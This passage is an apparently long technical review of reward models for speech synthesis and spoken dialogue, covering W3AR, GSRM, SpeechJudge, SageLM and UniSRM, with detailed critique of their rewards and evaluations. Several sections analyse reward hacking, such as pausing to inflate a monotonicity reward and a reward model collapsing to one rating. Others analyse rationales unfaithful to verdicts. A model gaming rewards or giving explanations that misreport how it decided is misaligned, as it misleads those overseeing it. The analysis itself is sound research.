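| Familiar collection | 5.25% | 3.21% | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Other collections | 8.92% | 4.54% | 3.81 | 4.15 |

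In direct comparisons, listeners preferred W3AR to the original 39.2% to 29.7% on the familiar collection and 42.0% to 34.4% on the others. The lead was smaller on the other collections, at 7.6 points instead of 9.5, although Wang and Sun describe the preference there as more decisive. Those collections also had fewer ties. W3AR also lowered WER for two other TTS systems, from 8.55% to 4.98% for VoiceCraft and from 2.92% to 2.71% for MaskGCT.

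One version of Whisper supplied the reward and another measured the errors, so the WER results partly reflect the choice of recogniser. The listening tests are better evidence that the speech improved. Both parts of the reward seem to matter, since WER on the familiar collection was 4.15% without purity and 4.98% without monotonicity.

It is less certain that the improvement came from rewarding words separately. Wang and Sun compared W3AR with two methods that score whole utterances, which reached WERs of 3.80% and 3.92% on the familiar collection and 5.90% and 6.72% on the others. But these methods also differed from W3AR in their training signals and algorithms. A run that averaged W3AR's own word rewards over each clip would isolate the effect, but Wang and Sun don't report one.

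The monotonicity formula may also allow reward hacking. Whisper divides audio into 20-millisecond frames, so a peak that moves forward by 0.2 seconds earns 0.76 and one that moves by 0.4 seconds earns 0.96. A policy could therefore gain reward by speaking more slowly or pausing between words. Wang and Sun intended the score to discourage unnatural pauses, but a long silence before the next word produces a large forward jump and nearly the maximum score. Their evaluation doesn't include speaking rate, which would show whether this happened.

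Some qualities, such as a voice's resemblance to the reference speaker, are spread over the whole clip. *M5-TTS* therefore combines both kinds of split. Speaker similarity and pauses produce an advantage for the whole clip, as described above. For wording, a program compares the transcript with the text, finds the wrong characters and maps them to the corresponding frames of audio. The 16 tokens in a frame share the resulting local advantage, which has a weight of 0.5. CER no longer counts as a score for the whole clip, so a wrong character doesn't lower the advantage of the words around it.

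## Reward models that give reasons before a score

Developers train reward models to write reasons before the score, hoping to make the score more accurate. The reasons in the training data usually come from another language model, called the teacher. GSRM's teacher received measurements of the sound, while the teachers for SpeechJudge and WavReward, two similar reward models, received the audio itself.

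Shen and colleagues chose measurements after two trials with Gemini-2.5-Pro. In the first, Gemini heard five rated conversations and then rated a sixth. Its ratings had a correlation with listeners' ratings of −0.050 for conversations from a TTS system and 0.140 for conversations from a separate speech model. In the second, it received a written list of pitch, loudness and duration measurements instead of audio, and the correlations rose to 0.133 and 0.193. Shen and colleagues concluded that such models reason well enough but miss fine details of delivery. The trials support this only weakly, because the ratings made without audio were further from the listeners' ratings, with mean squared error rising from 1.009 to 1.180 for the TTS conversations and from 0.531 to 0.814 for the others.

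### From vowels to ratings

Human raters scored each conversation for overall human-likeness and for six aspects: the strength of expression, whether the expression suited the context, intonation, pacing, mispronunciation, and the naturalness of fillers and sounds such as breaths. GSRM learns from texts that explain these scores. Shen and colleagues produced the texts in five steps and trained the model in a sixth:

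1. **Align.** A program matches the transcript to the recording and finds where each speech sound starts and ends. It keeps only the vowels, which are fairly stable and carry most of the intonation and rhythm.
2. **Measure.** For each vowel, the program records the average pitch, how much the pitch varies, how steeply it rises or falls, the average loudness, how much the loudness varies, and the duration. It measures pitch and loudness in the middle of the vowel, where neighbouring sounds interfere least.
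3. **Categorise.** The program adjusts for the speaker and the type of vowel, then replaces the numbers with words. The shortest tenth of vowels get "very low" for duration, the next 15% "low", the middle half "mid", the next 15% "high" and the longest tenth "very high". Loudness and the two measures of variation work the same way. Average pitch has fixed limits instead, with "mid" running from 160 to 220 Hz.
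4. **Write an evidence log.** GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reads each sentence with its vowel categories. It notes the likely context, any fillers, strengths and possible problems.
5. **Write a judgment.** GPT-4o then reads the whole log together with the human ratings and writes a justification that ends in exactly those ratings.
6. **Train on audio.** Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts sound, receives only the recording and learns to write the log, the judgment and the ratings. The training set has 4,579 conversations, or 62.8 hours.

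After training, GSRM needs no alignment or measurements, so it has to recognise a long vowel or a rising pitch from the sound itself. This table paraphrases part of its output for a conversation about capital cities and numbers, which listeners rated 3 out of 5 for human-likeness.

| Part of the output | Content |
|---|---|
| "Sounds like fun": context | A celebration |
| "Sounds like fun": strength | Lively, with varied pitch |
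| "Sounds like fun": possible problem | "Fun" varies so much in pitch that it may seem exaggerated |
| "Three": possible problem | The vowel is very long, so the pacing may be slow |
| "What's the first number?": possible problem | The vowel in "the" is quiet, perhaps a mispronunciation |
| Summary | Often expressive, but unsteady in places |
| Ratings | 4 for fillers, 3 for the other aspects and overall; mispronunciation present |

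The categories almost guarantee that GPT-4o will find something to mention. By definition, a fifth of all vowels have a "very low" or "very high" duration. If these extremes occurred independently, a sentence with 12 vowels would contain at least one of them 93% of the time, no matter how good the delivery was. Some of the supposed problems are also normal speech. For example, English speakers usually weaken the vowel in "the".

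The log also omits breaths and sighs unless the transcript includes them, because it covers only vowels. Its pitch limits are fixed, so a deep voice gets "low" for most of its vowels, and the category reflects the speaker more than the intonation.

### How closely GSRM matches listeners

GSRM trained on other conversations from the first collection and on none from the second.

| Predictor | Correlation, first collection | Correlation, second collection | Squared error, first | Squared error, second |
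|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer (same base model, no reasons) | 0.215 | 0.252 | 0.433 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4o reading the measurements | 0.100 | 0.277 | 0.549 | 0.317 |
| Regressor based on Audiobox-Aesthetics | 0.384 | 0.236 | 0.228 | 0.265 |
| GSRM | 0.401 | 0.465 | 0.332 | 0.230 |

On unfamiliar speech, GSRM's correlation is 0.465, far above the direct scorer's 0.252 and the 0.236 of the Audiobox-Aesthetics regressor, the better of the two regressors that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned. On familiar speech, GSRM leads that regressor by only 0.017. With 1,000 test conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.05, so this lead could be due to chance.

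The regressor also has the lower squared error on familiar speech. GSRM's error there is even larger than that of a program that gives every conversation the average rating. If a predictor's correlation with the ratings is r and the variance of the ratings is σ², its mean squared error can't be lower than

σ² × (1 − r²)

For the regressor, this means that σ² is at most 0.228 / (1 − 0.384²), or about 0.267. Always guessing the average gives an error of σ², so GSRM's error of 0.332 is worse than guessing the average. Rounding the training ratings to whole numbers may explain part of GSRM's error. A constant offset or a stretched scale doesn't affect GRPO, so correlation matters more than error for a reward. But a developer who wants to know where a familiar kind of voice falls on the five-point scale would do better with the regressor.

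Most other predictors also had higher correlations on the second collection than on the first. Only the two fine-tuned regressors did worse, which supports Shen and colleagues' criticism that such networks generalise poorly.

### What the reasons contributed

The direct scorer is the closest comparison to GSRM, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the same conversations. But the two differed in more than whether they wrote reasons. GSRM's training texts contained information from the pitch and duration measurements and from GPT-4o's interpretation of them, while the direct scorer learned only from the ratings. These texts may have taught GSRM to recognize intonation better, and it might keep that skill even if it gave only a score.

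GSRM's results are also averages over 16 judgments per conversation. Shen and colleagues describe this averaging only for GSRM. Averaging reduces noise and can also separate conversations that would tie if each received a single whole-number score.

Retraining GSRM with parts removed suggests that the measurements matter a great deal. Removing the evidence log and leaving only the final judgment lowered the correlation on the second collection by about 0.08. Keeping the log but removing pitch measurements lowered it by more than 0.12. A long rationale without pitch information was therefore less useful than a shorter one that could still include it. Removing duration had a moderate effect, and removing loudness had a smaller one. Among the rated aspects, intonation and pacing contributed most to the prediction, while fillers and non-speech sounds contributed least.

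Another experiment changed how GSRM learned. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the written texts for just 500 conversations, which gave a correlation of 0.249 on the second collection. They then used GRPO on the remaining 4,079. GSRM wrote its own reasons for these and received a reward for a rating close to the human one. They tried two rewards:

R = −|y − ŷ|

R = exp(−(y − ŷ)² / 2s²)

where y is the human rating, ŷ is GSRM's rating and s sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With the first reward, GSRM learned to give nearly every conversation the same rating, and the correlation dropped to 0.012. This is reward hacking in the reward model itself, since a safe guess in the middle is never far wrong. The second reward avoided the collapse but raised the correlation only to 0.270.

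That is barely better than the direct scorer, even though this version learned from the same ratings and wrote reasons before every score, so writing reasons was clearly not enough. Unlike the full GSRM, it didn't have GPT-4o's texts for 4,079 conversations or the measurements those texts described. GRPO may also have been a less effective way to train it, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

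The version of GSRM that judges transcripts allows a cleaner test of reasoning. It assesses whether a reply uses simple, colloquial wording, suits the context and sounds spontaneous. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, labelled 11,000 training transcripts on each aspect by majority vote over ten judgments. It then wrote a short analysis and an overall score from 0 to 3 for each transcript. Shen and colleagues trained one model to write analyses and scores, and another to give only the overall score.

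When the reward model gave reasons before a score, its scores had a correlation with GPT-OSS-120B's of 0.886 on familiar transcripts and 0.834 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.803 and 0.706 without reasoning. Training took about 95 steps with reasoning, instead of 200.

Acoustic measurements can't explain this gap because the texts contained none, and averaging can't explain it because both results are averages over ten predictions. But only the model with reasoning was trained on the scores for the three aspects. The same language model also produced both the labels and the reasons, so learning to imitate its reasoning should help predict its labels. Human listeners might have scored the replies differently. The tests used only 100 familiar and 130 unfamiliar transcripts.

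### Teachers that listen to the audio

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechJudge*, used a teacher model that takes the audio clips as input. They first had 69 annotators compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips over two months and mark which clip in each pair sounded more natural. The clips were in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. The annotators agreed unanimously on only 51.5% of pairs.

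Like GSRM, the reward model starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate the reasoned verdicts that Gemini-2.5-Flash produced for pairs of clips. They then trained it with GRPO on the pairs that Gemini-2.5-Flash had judged wrongly, rewarding it for agreeing with the human choice. For comparison, they trained a scalar model on the same preferences with the Bradley–Terry method.

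The test set contains 1,000 pairs on which all annotators agreed. None were ties, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| UTMOS | 53.7% |
| Lower word error rate | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training | 60.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% |
| Scalar model trained on the same preferences | 72.7% |
| SpeechJudge, one judgment | 77.2% |
| SpeechJudge, ten judgments combined | 79.4% |

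Even with one judgment per pair, SpeechJudge beats the scalar model by 4.5 points, or 45 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. This is stronger evidence that written reasons help than GSRM's lead over the direct scorer, because it doesn't depend on averaging. But SpeechJudge also learned from Gemini's texts and had a separate training stage on difficult pairs. It takes both clips as input together, whereas a Bradley–Terry model normally scores each clip separately. Testing a model that compared both clips but wrote only a verdict would show how much the reasons add.

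SpeechJudge also outperformed its own teacher by eight points, so the teacher's ability to perceive audio doesn't limit how well the student can judge it. However, the human choices did not correct SpeechJudge's descriptions of the sound.

SpeechJudge was much less accurate on newer synthetic speech. Song and colleagues tested it on 400 Chinese pairs from its own benchmark and on the 207 pairs from newer TTS systems that they also used to test CER. For the newer pairs, they kept only those on which at least seven of ten annotators preferred the same clip.

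| Judge | Pairs from SpeechJudge's benchmark | Pairs from newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |
| REAL-Judge | 84.4% | 65.4% |

On the newer speech, two general-purpose models did better than SpeechJudge and UniSRM. Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of six or seven points, so most of the differences between judges are uncertain, but accuracy clearly drops for every judge. A judge that works well on older systems may therefore be a poor reward for a newer one.

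REAL-Judge, Song and colleagues' own reward model, was trained on reports produced by several models. Two audio models analysed each pair independently, while another program supplied timestamps. A text model compared the analyses and had the audio models check disputed passages again. Song and colleagues kept a report only if its verdict matched the human preference, which left 11,947 pairs. Training on these reports raised the accuracy of the base model, MiMo-Audio, from 68.4% to 84.4% on the older speech and from 54.0% to 65.4% on the newer speech. Song and colleagues did not train a scalar model on the same pairs, so the gain could come from the human preferences as much as from the reasons.

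REAL-Judge also receives time markers in the audio, one every two seconds. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on both tests. Placing one every second was hardly better than using none, perhaps because too many markers break up the sound.

Other reward models deal with dialogue, where a judge must also assess whether the reply suits the speaker and the situation. *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates spoken dialogue models. According to Shen and colleagues, it judges attributes such as age, gender, pitch and volume, and learns its reasons from a teacher that receives the audio. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both reward modelling and benchmarking for spoken dialogue, with a focus on modality and colloquialness. GSRM's transcript judge also scores colloquialness, favouring contractions and short sentences over formal or bookish language.

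### Where scalar models win

Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in which a scalar model did best. They trained scalar, semi-scalar and generative models on MOS-Pref, a dataset of 55,333 pairs drawn from five collections of rated audio, which include synthetic speech, phone calls, singing and recordings cleaned by noise suppressors. They tested the models on 9,240 other pairs, including 3,000 from a sixth collection not used in training. The table shows the share of pairs in which each model scored the better-rated clip higher.

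| Model and training | All pairs | Synthetic speech (SOMOS) | Singing (SingMOS) | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, trained on pairs | 80.0% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| Semi-scalar, trained on pairs | 78.8% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| Scalar, trained on MOS | 75.8% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Semi-scalar, trained on MOS | 77.0% | 75.2% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Generative, imitation only | 74.6% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
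| Generative, with GRPO | 76.9% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Generative, with DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | 77.6% | 74.4% | 77.5% | 73.1% |

The scalar model trained on pairs was the most accurate overall, as well as on synthetic speech and on the unfamiliar collection. The last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that single-score networks generalise poorly. For scalar models, whether they were trained on pairs or on MOS mattered more than the type of model.

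Writing a description first helped in some cases. On singing, the best scalar model lost to the semi-scalar model by 3.4 points, and also lost to both generative models trained with reinforcement learning. A description also improved overall accuracy by 1.2 points for models trained on the MOS, but lowered it by the same amount for models trained on pairs. Perhaps a description helps make up for a poor training target and adds little to a good one.

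The test may have put generative models at a disadvantage. Their whole-number scores can tie, and Cao and colleagues counted a tie as an error. A scalar model's scores almost never tie. The generative models also gave only one judgment per pair. Combining ten judgments gained SpeechJudge 2.2 points. A similar gain here would nearly close the 2.4-point gap between the scalar model and the best generative model in the table, but it would require ten times as many judgments.

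Flawed descriptions in the training data could be another reason for the gap. Four people checked 100 of the descriptions that Gemini-2.5-Pro had written and found that 70% matched their own judgment of the sound. Four people also checked a sample of the preference labels and agreed with 82% of them, so the labels were more reliable training data than the descriptions.

Scalar models also rank clips more consistently. They give each clip one score, so they can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A generative model that compares clips in pairs can produce such cycles. The version trained only by imitation did so in 2.8% of 565 groups of three clips, and reinforcement learning reduced this to one group, or 0.2%.

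To improve the generative models on close pairs, Cao and colleagues changed the reward used to train them. The original reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The new reward depends on Δ, the difference in MOS between the two clips, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

R = 1 + (cos(πΔ) + 1) / 2, if the verdict is correct

R = −1 + (cos(πΔ) − 1) / 2, otherwise

A correct verdict earns about 2 when the pair's ratings are almost equal and 1 when they are far apart. A wrong verdict earns about −1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Cao and colleagues credit the new reward with raising overall accuracy from 76.9% to 78.0% with GRPO and from 77.6% to 78.1% with DAPO.

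The formulas suggest a different explanation. GRPO compares four judgments of the same pair, so Δ is the same for all four. The rewards in a group can take only two values, always three points apart, compared with two for the original reward. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference in spacing. If three of the four judgments are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73 under either reward, whatever Δ is.

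Unless the software departed from this standard calculation, the new reward could not have changed the training. The improvement would then most likely come from ordinary variation between training runs, and differences of about one point in the table would be unreliable, including the scalar model's lead over the semi-scalar one. The scalar model's lead over the generative models is larger and therefore more reliable.

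SpeechJudge and MOS-Pref may have produced opposite results because they measure different things. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that MOS-Pref concerns perceived quality and doesn't model prosody, emotion or speaking style, while SpeechJudge's annotators chose the more natural clip. Written reasons might be more useful for judging delivery than for detecting noise. The SOMOS results weaken this explanation. All SOMOS clips use the same vocoder, the component that produces the final sound, so differences in rating should depend more on pronunciation and delivery than on sound quality, yet the scalar model still beat the best generative model by 2.2 points. SpeechJudge's advantage could instead come from its newer base model or its extra training on difficult pairs. Its test also left out every pair on which annotators disagreed, whereas MOS-Pref includes pairs with almost identical ratings.

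## When the stated reasons and the verdict come apart

A reward model can choose the right clip and still generate a false explanation for its choice. Suppose a model always chooses the louder of two clips, and clip B is louder. The table shows three explanations it might generate for choosing B.

| Rationale | Plausible | Consistent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B's intonation is livelier." | Yes | Yes | No |
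| "A's intonation is livelier." | No | No | No |
| "B is louder." | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

A rationale is plausible if a reader would accept it as a good reason for the verdict, consistent if it supports the verdict, and faithful if it reports what determined the verdict. Whether it describes the sound correctly is separate from all three. B's intonation may well be livelier, which would make the first rationale true, but the reward model would have chosen B even if it were not.

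### Reasons written for a known answer

GPT-4o already had the human ratings when it wrote the judgments that GSRM learned from. Shen and colleagues instructed it that its reasoning "must appear fully self-derived" and must not hint at the ratings. They say that this keeps the reasoning faithful to the ratings, but it ensures only that the two are consistent, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning to fit the ratings.

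GSRM is given no ratings when it scores a new clip, and it generates its reasons before its scores. But in its training examples, GPT-4o wrote the reasons to support a rating that was already in the prompt. Given a different rating, GPT-4o might have used the same evidence log to support that one.

Two of GSRM's published examples show that the stated reasons can match the verdict only loosely. One is the conversation about capital cities and numbers described earlier.

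| | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of expression | 3 | 3 |
| Suitability of expression | 4 | 3 |
| Intonation | 4 | 3 |
| Fillers and other sounds | 5 | 4 |
| Pacing | 3 | 3 |
| Mispronunciation | Absent | Present |
| GSRM's overall rating | 2 | 3 |
| Listeners' overall rating | 2 | 3 |

The first conversation scores at least as high as the second on every aspect, but its overall rating is lower, at 2. GSRM's evidence log lists a strength for each of the first conversation's seven sentences and a possible problem for five of them. The summary attributes the 2 to uneven expression and pacing, although both conversations got a 3 for pacing. The overall ratings match the listeners', so they probably reflect something in the audio that is missing from GSRM's text.

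The mismatch may come from the listeners' own ratings. If they often rated each aspect well but the conversation poorly overall, GPT-4o had to explain that combination, and GSRM would have learned to do the same. The mismatch also affects the reward. The five numerical aspect ratings average 3.8 for the first conversation and 3.2 for the second, so a reward based mainly on this average would favour the conversation that listeners found less human.

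### Training on the final score alone

Reinforcement learning can make the mismatch worse. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SageLM*, trained a reward model to compare two spoken replies to the same written query. It decides which reply wins, or declares a tie, on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, following instructions, and using the right voice or emotion. They first tried GRPO with this reward:

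R = exp(−(ŝ − s)² / 2σ²) + 0.5 F

where ŝ is the score given by the model, s is the reference score from 1 to 5, σ sets how quickly the reward falls with the error, and F is 1 if the output has a reasoning part and an answer part in the required format. The content of the reasoning has no effect on the reward. An explanation that praises a reply throughout and then gives it the correct score of 2 earns the full 1.5.

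Ge and colleagues read 100 outputs of the model trained this way and found that the explanation contradicted the score in 39. Given the small sample, the true share could be from about 30% to 50%.

They also tried two kinds of supervised training, one on labels alone and one on labels with explanations from GPT-4. GRPO gave more accurate scores than training on labels alone, and the two were about equally good at comparing replies. Training with explanations did better than both on every measure. Only the explanations differed between the two supervised runs, so this is a fairly direct test of what explanations add. However, the test covered only the four aspects that concern the content of a reply, which a transcript mostly reveals.

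Ge and colleagues therefore trained the final model, SageLM, on labels with explanations. Human evaluators found that its rationales matched its verdicts in 90.89% of cases. The contrast with 39 contradictions in 100 is large, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the final model also had far more training data. A comparison using a smaller base model wasn't controlled either. That model reached 59.2% accuracy on content after GRPO and 70.6% after supervised training, but Ge and colleagues ran GRPO for one pass through the data and supervised training for three, because GRPO takes a lot of compute.

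SageLM also learned to explain its verdicts from rationales that weren't based on listening. For content, GPT-4 had rated written replies, another language model (Qwen2.5-32B) reworded its reasons as comparisons, and TTS systems read the replies aloud. For emotion and voice, Ge and colleagues knew the correct label in advance because they had requested, for example, one happy clip and one sad one. For most of these pairs, Qwen2.5-32B wrote a rationale from the instruction, the text of both replies and the label, without the audio. Training on such rationales teaches a model to make its explanation agree with its verdict, which it could do regardless of how it reached the verdict.

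A diagram in the SageLM paper shows each verdict before its explanation. If SageLM writes its output in that order, the explanation for an aspect cannot have influenced the verdict on it.

*SageLM* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that reversing the order of the two replies left the verdict unchanged in 84.95% of cases for content and 96.10% for voice and emotion. This result bears on faithfulness, though Ge and colleagues present it as a sign of robustness. In the other 15% of content cases, the order of the replies or the randomness in how SageLM samples its words affected the verdict, so an explanation that mentions only helpfulness or honesty leaves out part of what decided those cases.

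GSRM's failed reinforcement learning is a more extreme case. Training with a reward based on distance from the human rating led the model to give nearly every conversation the same rating, and its squared error on the second collection rose from 0.275 to 0.435. If a rating hardly varies from clip to clip, no description of a particular clip can explain it, so even an accurate account of the pacing would be unfaithful to how the model reached its rating.

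The replacement reward, which has the same bell shape as the one in SageLM, discourages this kind of hedging, though it still depends only on the number. Suppose the audio leaves ratings of 2 and 4 equally likely. With the distance reward, guesses of 2, 3 and 4 all have an expected reward of −1, so a model loses no reward by always answering 3. With the bell-shaped reward and a width of 0.5, a guess of 3 earns 0.14 on average, while a guess of 2 or 4 earns 0.50.

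Shen and colleagues suspect that the base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, had learned too little about the sound of speech for reinforcement learning to build on, and that it needed supervised training to learn more.

### How UniSRM rewards its own reasoning

Wang and colleagues cite SageLM's contradictions as a reason for designing UniSRM differently. They kept reinforcement learning but added a reward for the scores inside the rationale. UniSRM, also based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, handles four tasks.

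| Task | Dimensions | Source of the reference scores | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two readings of a text | Text fidelity, speaker similarity, expressiveness, naturalness | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 498 |
| Rate one clip | Noise, distortion, speed, continuity, naturalness, listening effort, overall quality | People | 1,852 |
| Choose the reading that suits a described scene | Text fidelity, style, naturalness | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 542 English, 506 Chinese |
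| Choose the better next turn in a spoken dialogue | Intent, speaker consistency, context, emotion, naturalness | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 126 |

For the first task, Wang and colleagues paired clips from four TTS systems with each other and with the original recording. They labeled the clip with the higher total score from Gemini as preferred. They shuffled the order of the clips and removed preferences that formed a cycle. The second task uses QualiSpeech, an existing dataset with ratings and written descriptions.

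In the third task, GPT-4.1 invented a scene for an emotional recording, such as an angry sentence. The competing clip has the wrong emotion, the wrong words or both. The fourth task starts from recorded dialogues, and UniSRM receives all the earlier turns as audio. The worse candidate says something unsuitable, sounds wrong (for example, because the voice has changed), or does both.

Training has two stages. In the first, UniSRM learns its output format from 33,061 examples. For a pair, this includes adding up each clip's scores before the verdict, and for a single clip, a description comes before the seven scores. In the second stage, GRPO generates eight judgments for each of 9,674 further examples and rewards them by this formula:

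R = R_format + R_accuracy + R_dimensions

R_format is 0 if the output has the required format and −1 if it doesn't. R_accuracy is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_dimensions, which Wang and colleagues call the reasoning-consistent reward, is the share of dimensions on which UniSRM and the reference scores favour the same clip:

R_dimensions = (1/D) × Σ [sign(aᵢ − bᵢ) = sign(aᵢ* − bᵢ*)]

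Here D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ and bᵢ are UniSRM's scores for clips A and B on dimension i, and the asterisks mark the reference scores. The bracket is 1 if the two signs are equal and 0 otherwise, so a tie matches only another tie.

Suppose UniSRM gives clip A scores of 8, 7, 6 and 7 and clip B scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8. The reference scores are 9, 6, 5 and 6 for A and 8, 7, 8 and 8 for B. In both sets, A scores higher on the first dimension and B scores higher on the third and fourth. On the second, UniSRM scores the clips equally, but B has the higher reference score. The sign of the difference between the clips therefore matches on three of the four dimensions, so R_dimensions is 0.75. The reference totals are 26 for A and 31 for B, so B is the correct verdict. The table compares this judgment with three others for the same pair.

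| Dimension scores | Verdict | Verdict follows from the scores? | Signs that match | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | B | Yes | 3 of 4 | 1.75 |
| A higher on all four | B | No | 1 of 4 | 1.25 |
| As in the example | A | No | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| A higher on all four | A | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The judgment that scores A higher throughout and then picks B contradicts itself, but its reward is one point higher than that of the judgment that gives the same scores and picks A. Despite its name, the reasoning-consistent reward measures agreement with the reference dimensions and does not depend on whether the verdict follows from UniSRM's own scores.

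UniSRM can earn the full reward of 2 even when its scores contradict its verdict. If the reference scores are 9, 8, 8 and 2 for clip A and 8, 7, 7 and 9 for clip B, A leads on three dimensions but B wins on the total, 31 to 27. UniSRM could give A 8, 8, 8 and 7 and B 7, 7, 7 and 8, which matches every sign but favours A by 31 to 29, and still get full marks for answering B. Such cases may be rare. An extra reward for picking the clip with the higher total in its own scores would fix this without needing reference scores. Wang and colleagues could also count how often UniSRM's verdict matches its totals, but they don't report this.

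For single clips, the connection to reasoning is weaker still. R_accuracy depends on the error in the overall score, and R_dimensions on the average error across all seven scores, including the overall one:

R_accuracy = 1 − |error| / 4

R_dimensions = 1 − (average |error|) / 4

The seven scores are part of the answer, but the description before them does not affect either reward. UniSRM could describe a recording as clean, give it 2 out of 5 for noise, and still earn full marks if 2 is correct.

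Within GRPO, this accuracy reward is equivalent to the distance reward that failed for GSRM, because normalising within the group removes the 1 and the 4. But UniSRM didn't collapse when Wang and colleagues trained it with GRPO on accuracy alone. The correlation between its overall scores and the human ones rose from 0.534 to 0.542. UniSRM had already learned from 10,558 supervised examples of this task, whereas GSRM had started from 500, which supports Shen and colleagues' explanation of why the reward failed for GSRM.

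### What the extra reward changed

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a version trained by GRPO on accuracy alone and a version without GRPO. The table shows the accuracy of each in percent and, for reference, the accuracy of a rule that chooses the clip with the lower WER.

| Test | Lower WER | No GRPO | GRPO on accuracy alone | Full UniSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 59.24 | 60.24 | 60.44 | 65.06 |
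| Single clip | – | 39.20 | 37.58 | 39.74 |
| Scene, English | 61.44 | 67.16 | 80.81 | 85.61 |
| Scene, Chinese | 56.92 | 70.95 | 81.42 | 91.30 |
| Dialogue | 84.10 | 74.60 | 82.54 | 88.89 |

On the 498 pairs of readings, GRPO trained on accuracy alone gained one pair, and the dimension reward added another 23. The full model beat the WER rule by 29 pairs. With a margin of error of about four points on each figure, these gains are probably real but modest. Gains were larger on the scene tests, where most of the improvement in English came from ordinary GRPO.

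Accuracy-only training also made some of the stated scores worse. This table shows how often, in percent, each dimension's scores favoured the same clip as the reference scores.

| Dimension | No GRPO | GRPO on accuracy alone | Full UniSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings: text fidelity | 83.53 | 76.89 | 83.33 |
| Readings: speaker similarity | 57.83 | 59.22 | 62.25 |
| Readings: expressiveness | 59.84 | 60.23 | 61.24 |
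| Readings: naturalness | 42.37 | 39.76 | 43.98 |
| Dialogue: intent | 69.15 | 68.25 | 86.51 |
| Dialogue: speaker consistency | 53.17 | 57.14 | 72.22 |
| Dialogue: context | 69.05 | 67.46 | 83.33 |
| Dialogue: emotion | 50.79 | 65.87 | 88.89 |
| Dialogue: naturalness | 61.90 | 68.25 | 88.89 |

On pairs of readings, accuracy fell by 6.6 points for text fidelity and 2.6 for naturalness, but hardly changed for the verdict. In the dialogue test, accuracy on intent and context fell slightly. The verdict there was right 82.54% of the time, although no dimension was right more than 68.25% of the time. One would expect this if the verdict no longer depended much on the scores written before it. On single clips, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.506 to 0.418 for naturalness, and by less for noise, speed and listening effort.

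Wang and colleagues conclude that rewarding accuracy alone lets the reasoning drift, and that the dimension reward corrects this. The correction was incomplete on single clips, where the full model still did worse than the version without GRPO on naturalness (0.473), listening effort (0.478 against 0.481) and speed (0.209 against 0.268).

Part of the benefit may be unrelated to reasoning. An accuracy reward of 0 or 1 gives GRPO no training signal when all eight judgments in a group reach the same verdict. If UniSRM is right 90% of the time on a pair, all eight will be correct in 43% of its groups. The dimension reward can still differ between judgments in such a group, so GRPO can still learn from them. A control that rewarded some other fine-grained measure of the verdict, such as UniSRM's confidence in it, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

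The scene tests suggest that the dimensions may be less separate than they look. In English, all three versions of UniSRM are exactly as accurate on style as on the verdict, and in Chinese the two differ by one or two items. The competing clips often had the wrong emotion, so style largely determined which clip was better. In the dialogue test, the fully trained version is also exactly as accurate on emotion and naturalness as on the verdict. If Gemini tended to score the winner higher on everything, UniSRM could earn most of the dimension reward by picking a winner and then giving it higher scores on every dimension. The scores would then agree with the verdict only because they were derived from it.

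### How good the evidence for UniSRM is

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of the written reasons from 0 (no concrete evidence) to 2 (several concrete observations that clearly support the decision).

| Test | GRPO on accuracy alone | Full UniSRM |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Scene, English | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Dialogue | 1.95 | 1.98 |

The full model scored higher on all three. But Wang and colleagues say GPT-4.1 judged the reasoning, and they don't mention giving it the audio. Without the audio, it couldn't tell invented details from observed ones, so the ratings measure plausibility and consistency. In the dialogue test, the accuracy-only version got 1.95 out of 2, even though its dimension scores favoured the wrong clip, or failed to match the reference, about a third of the time.

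The reference scores are also a weak point. Outside the single-clip task, they come from Gemini, so a better match means UniSRM scores more like Gemini. Shen and colleagues had found almost no correlation between Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratings of conversations and listeners' ratings, although that was a different task. People checked the preference labels, but not the dimension scores or the explanations. For pairs of readings, Wang and colleagues report that three annotators judged each pair in the reinforcement learning and test sets, and that a pair was kept only if a majority agreed with Gemini's label.

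This filter is weaker than it sounds, because three people choosing between A and B always produce a majority, and a random label would agree with that majority half the time. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pairs the filter removed, which would show how far the agreement exceeded chance. The labels are open to doubt because two newer Gemini models chose the labelled clip in only 60.44% and 60.67% of the remaining test pairs, all of which carry Gemini-2.0-Flash's label.

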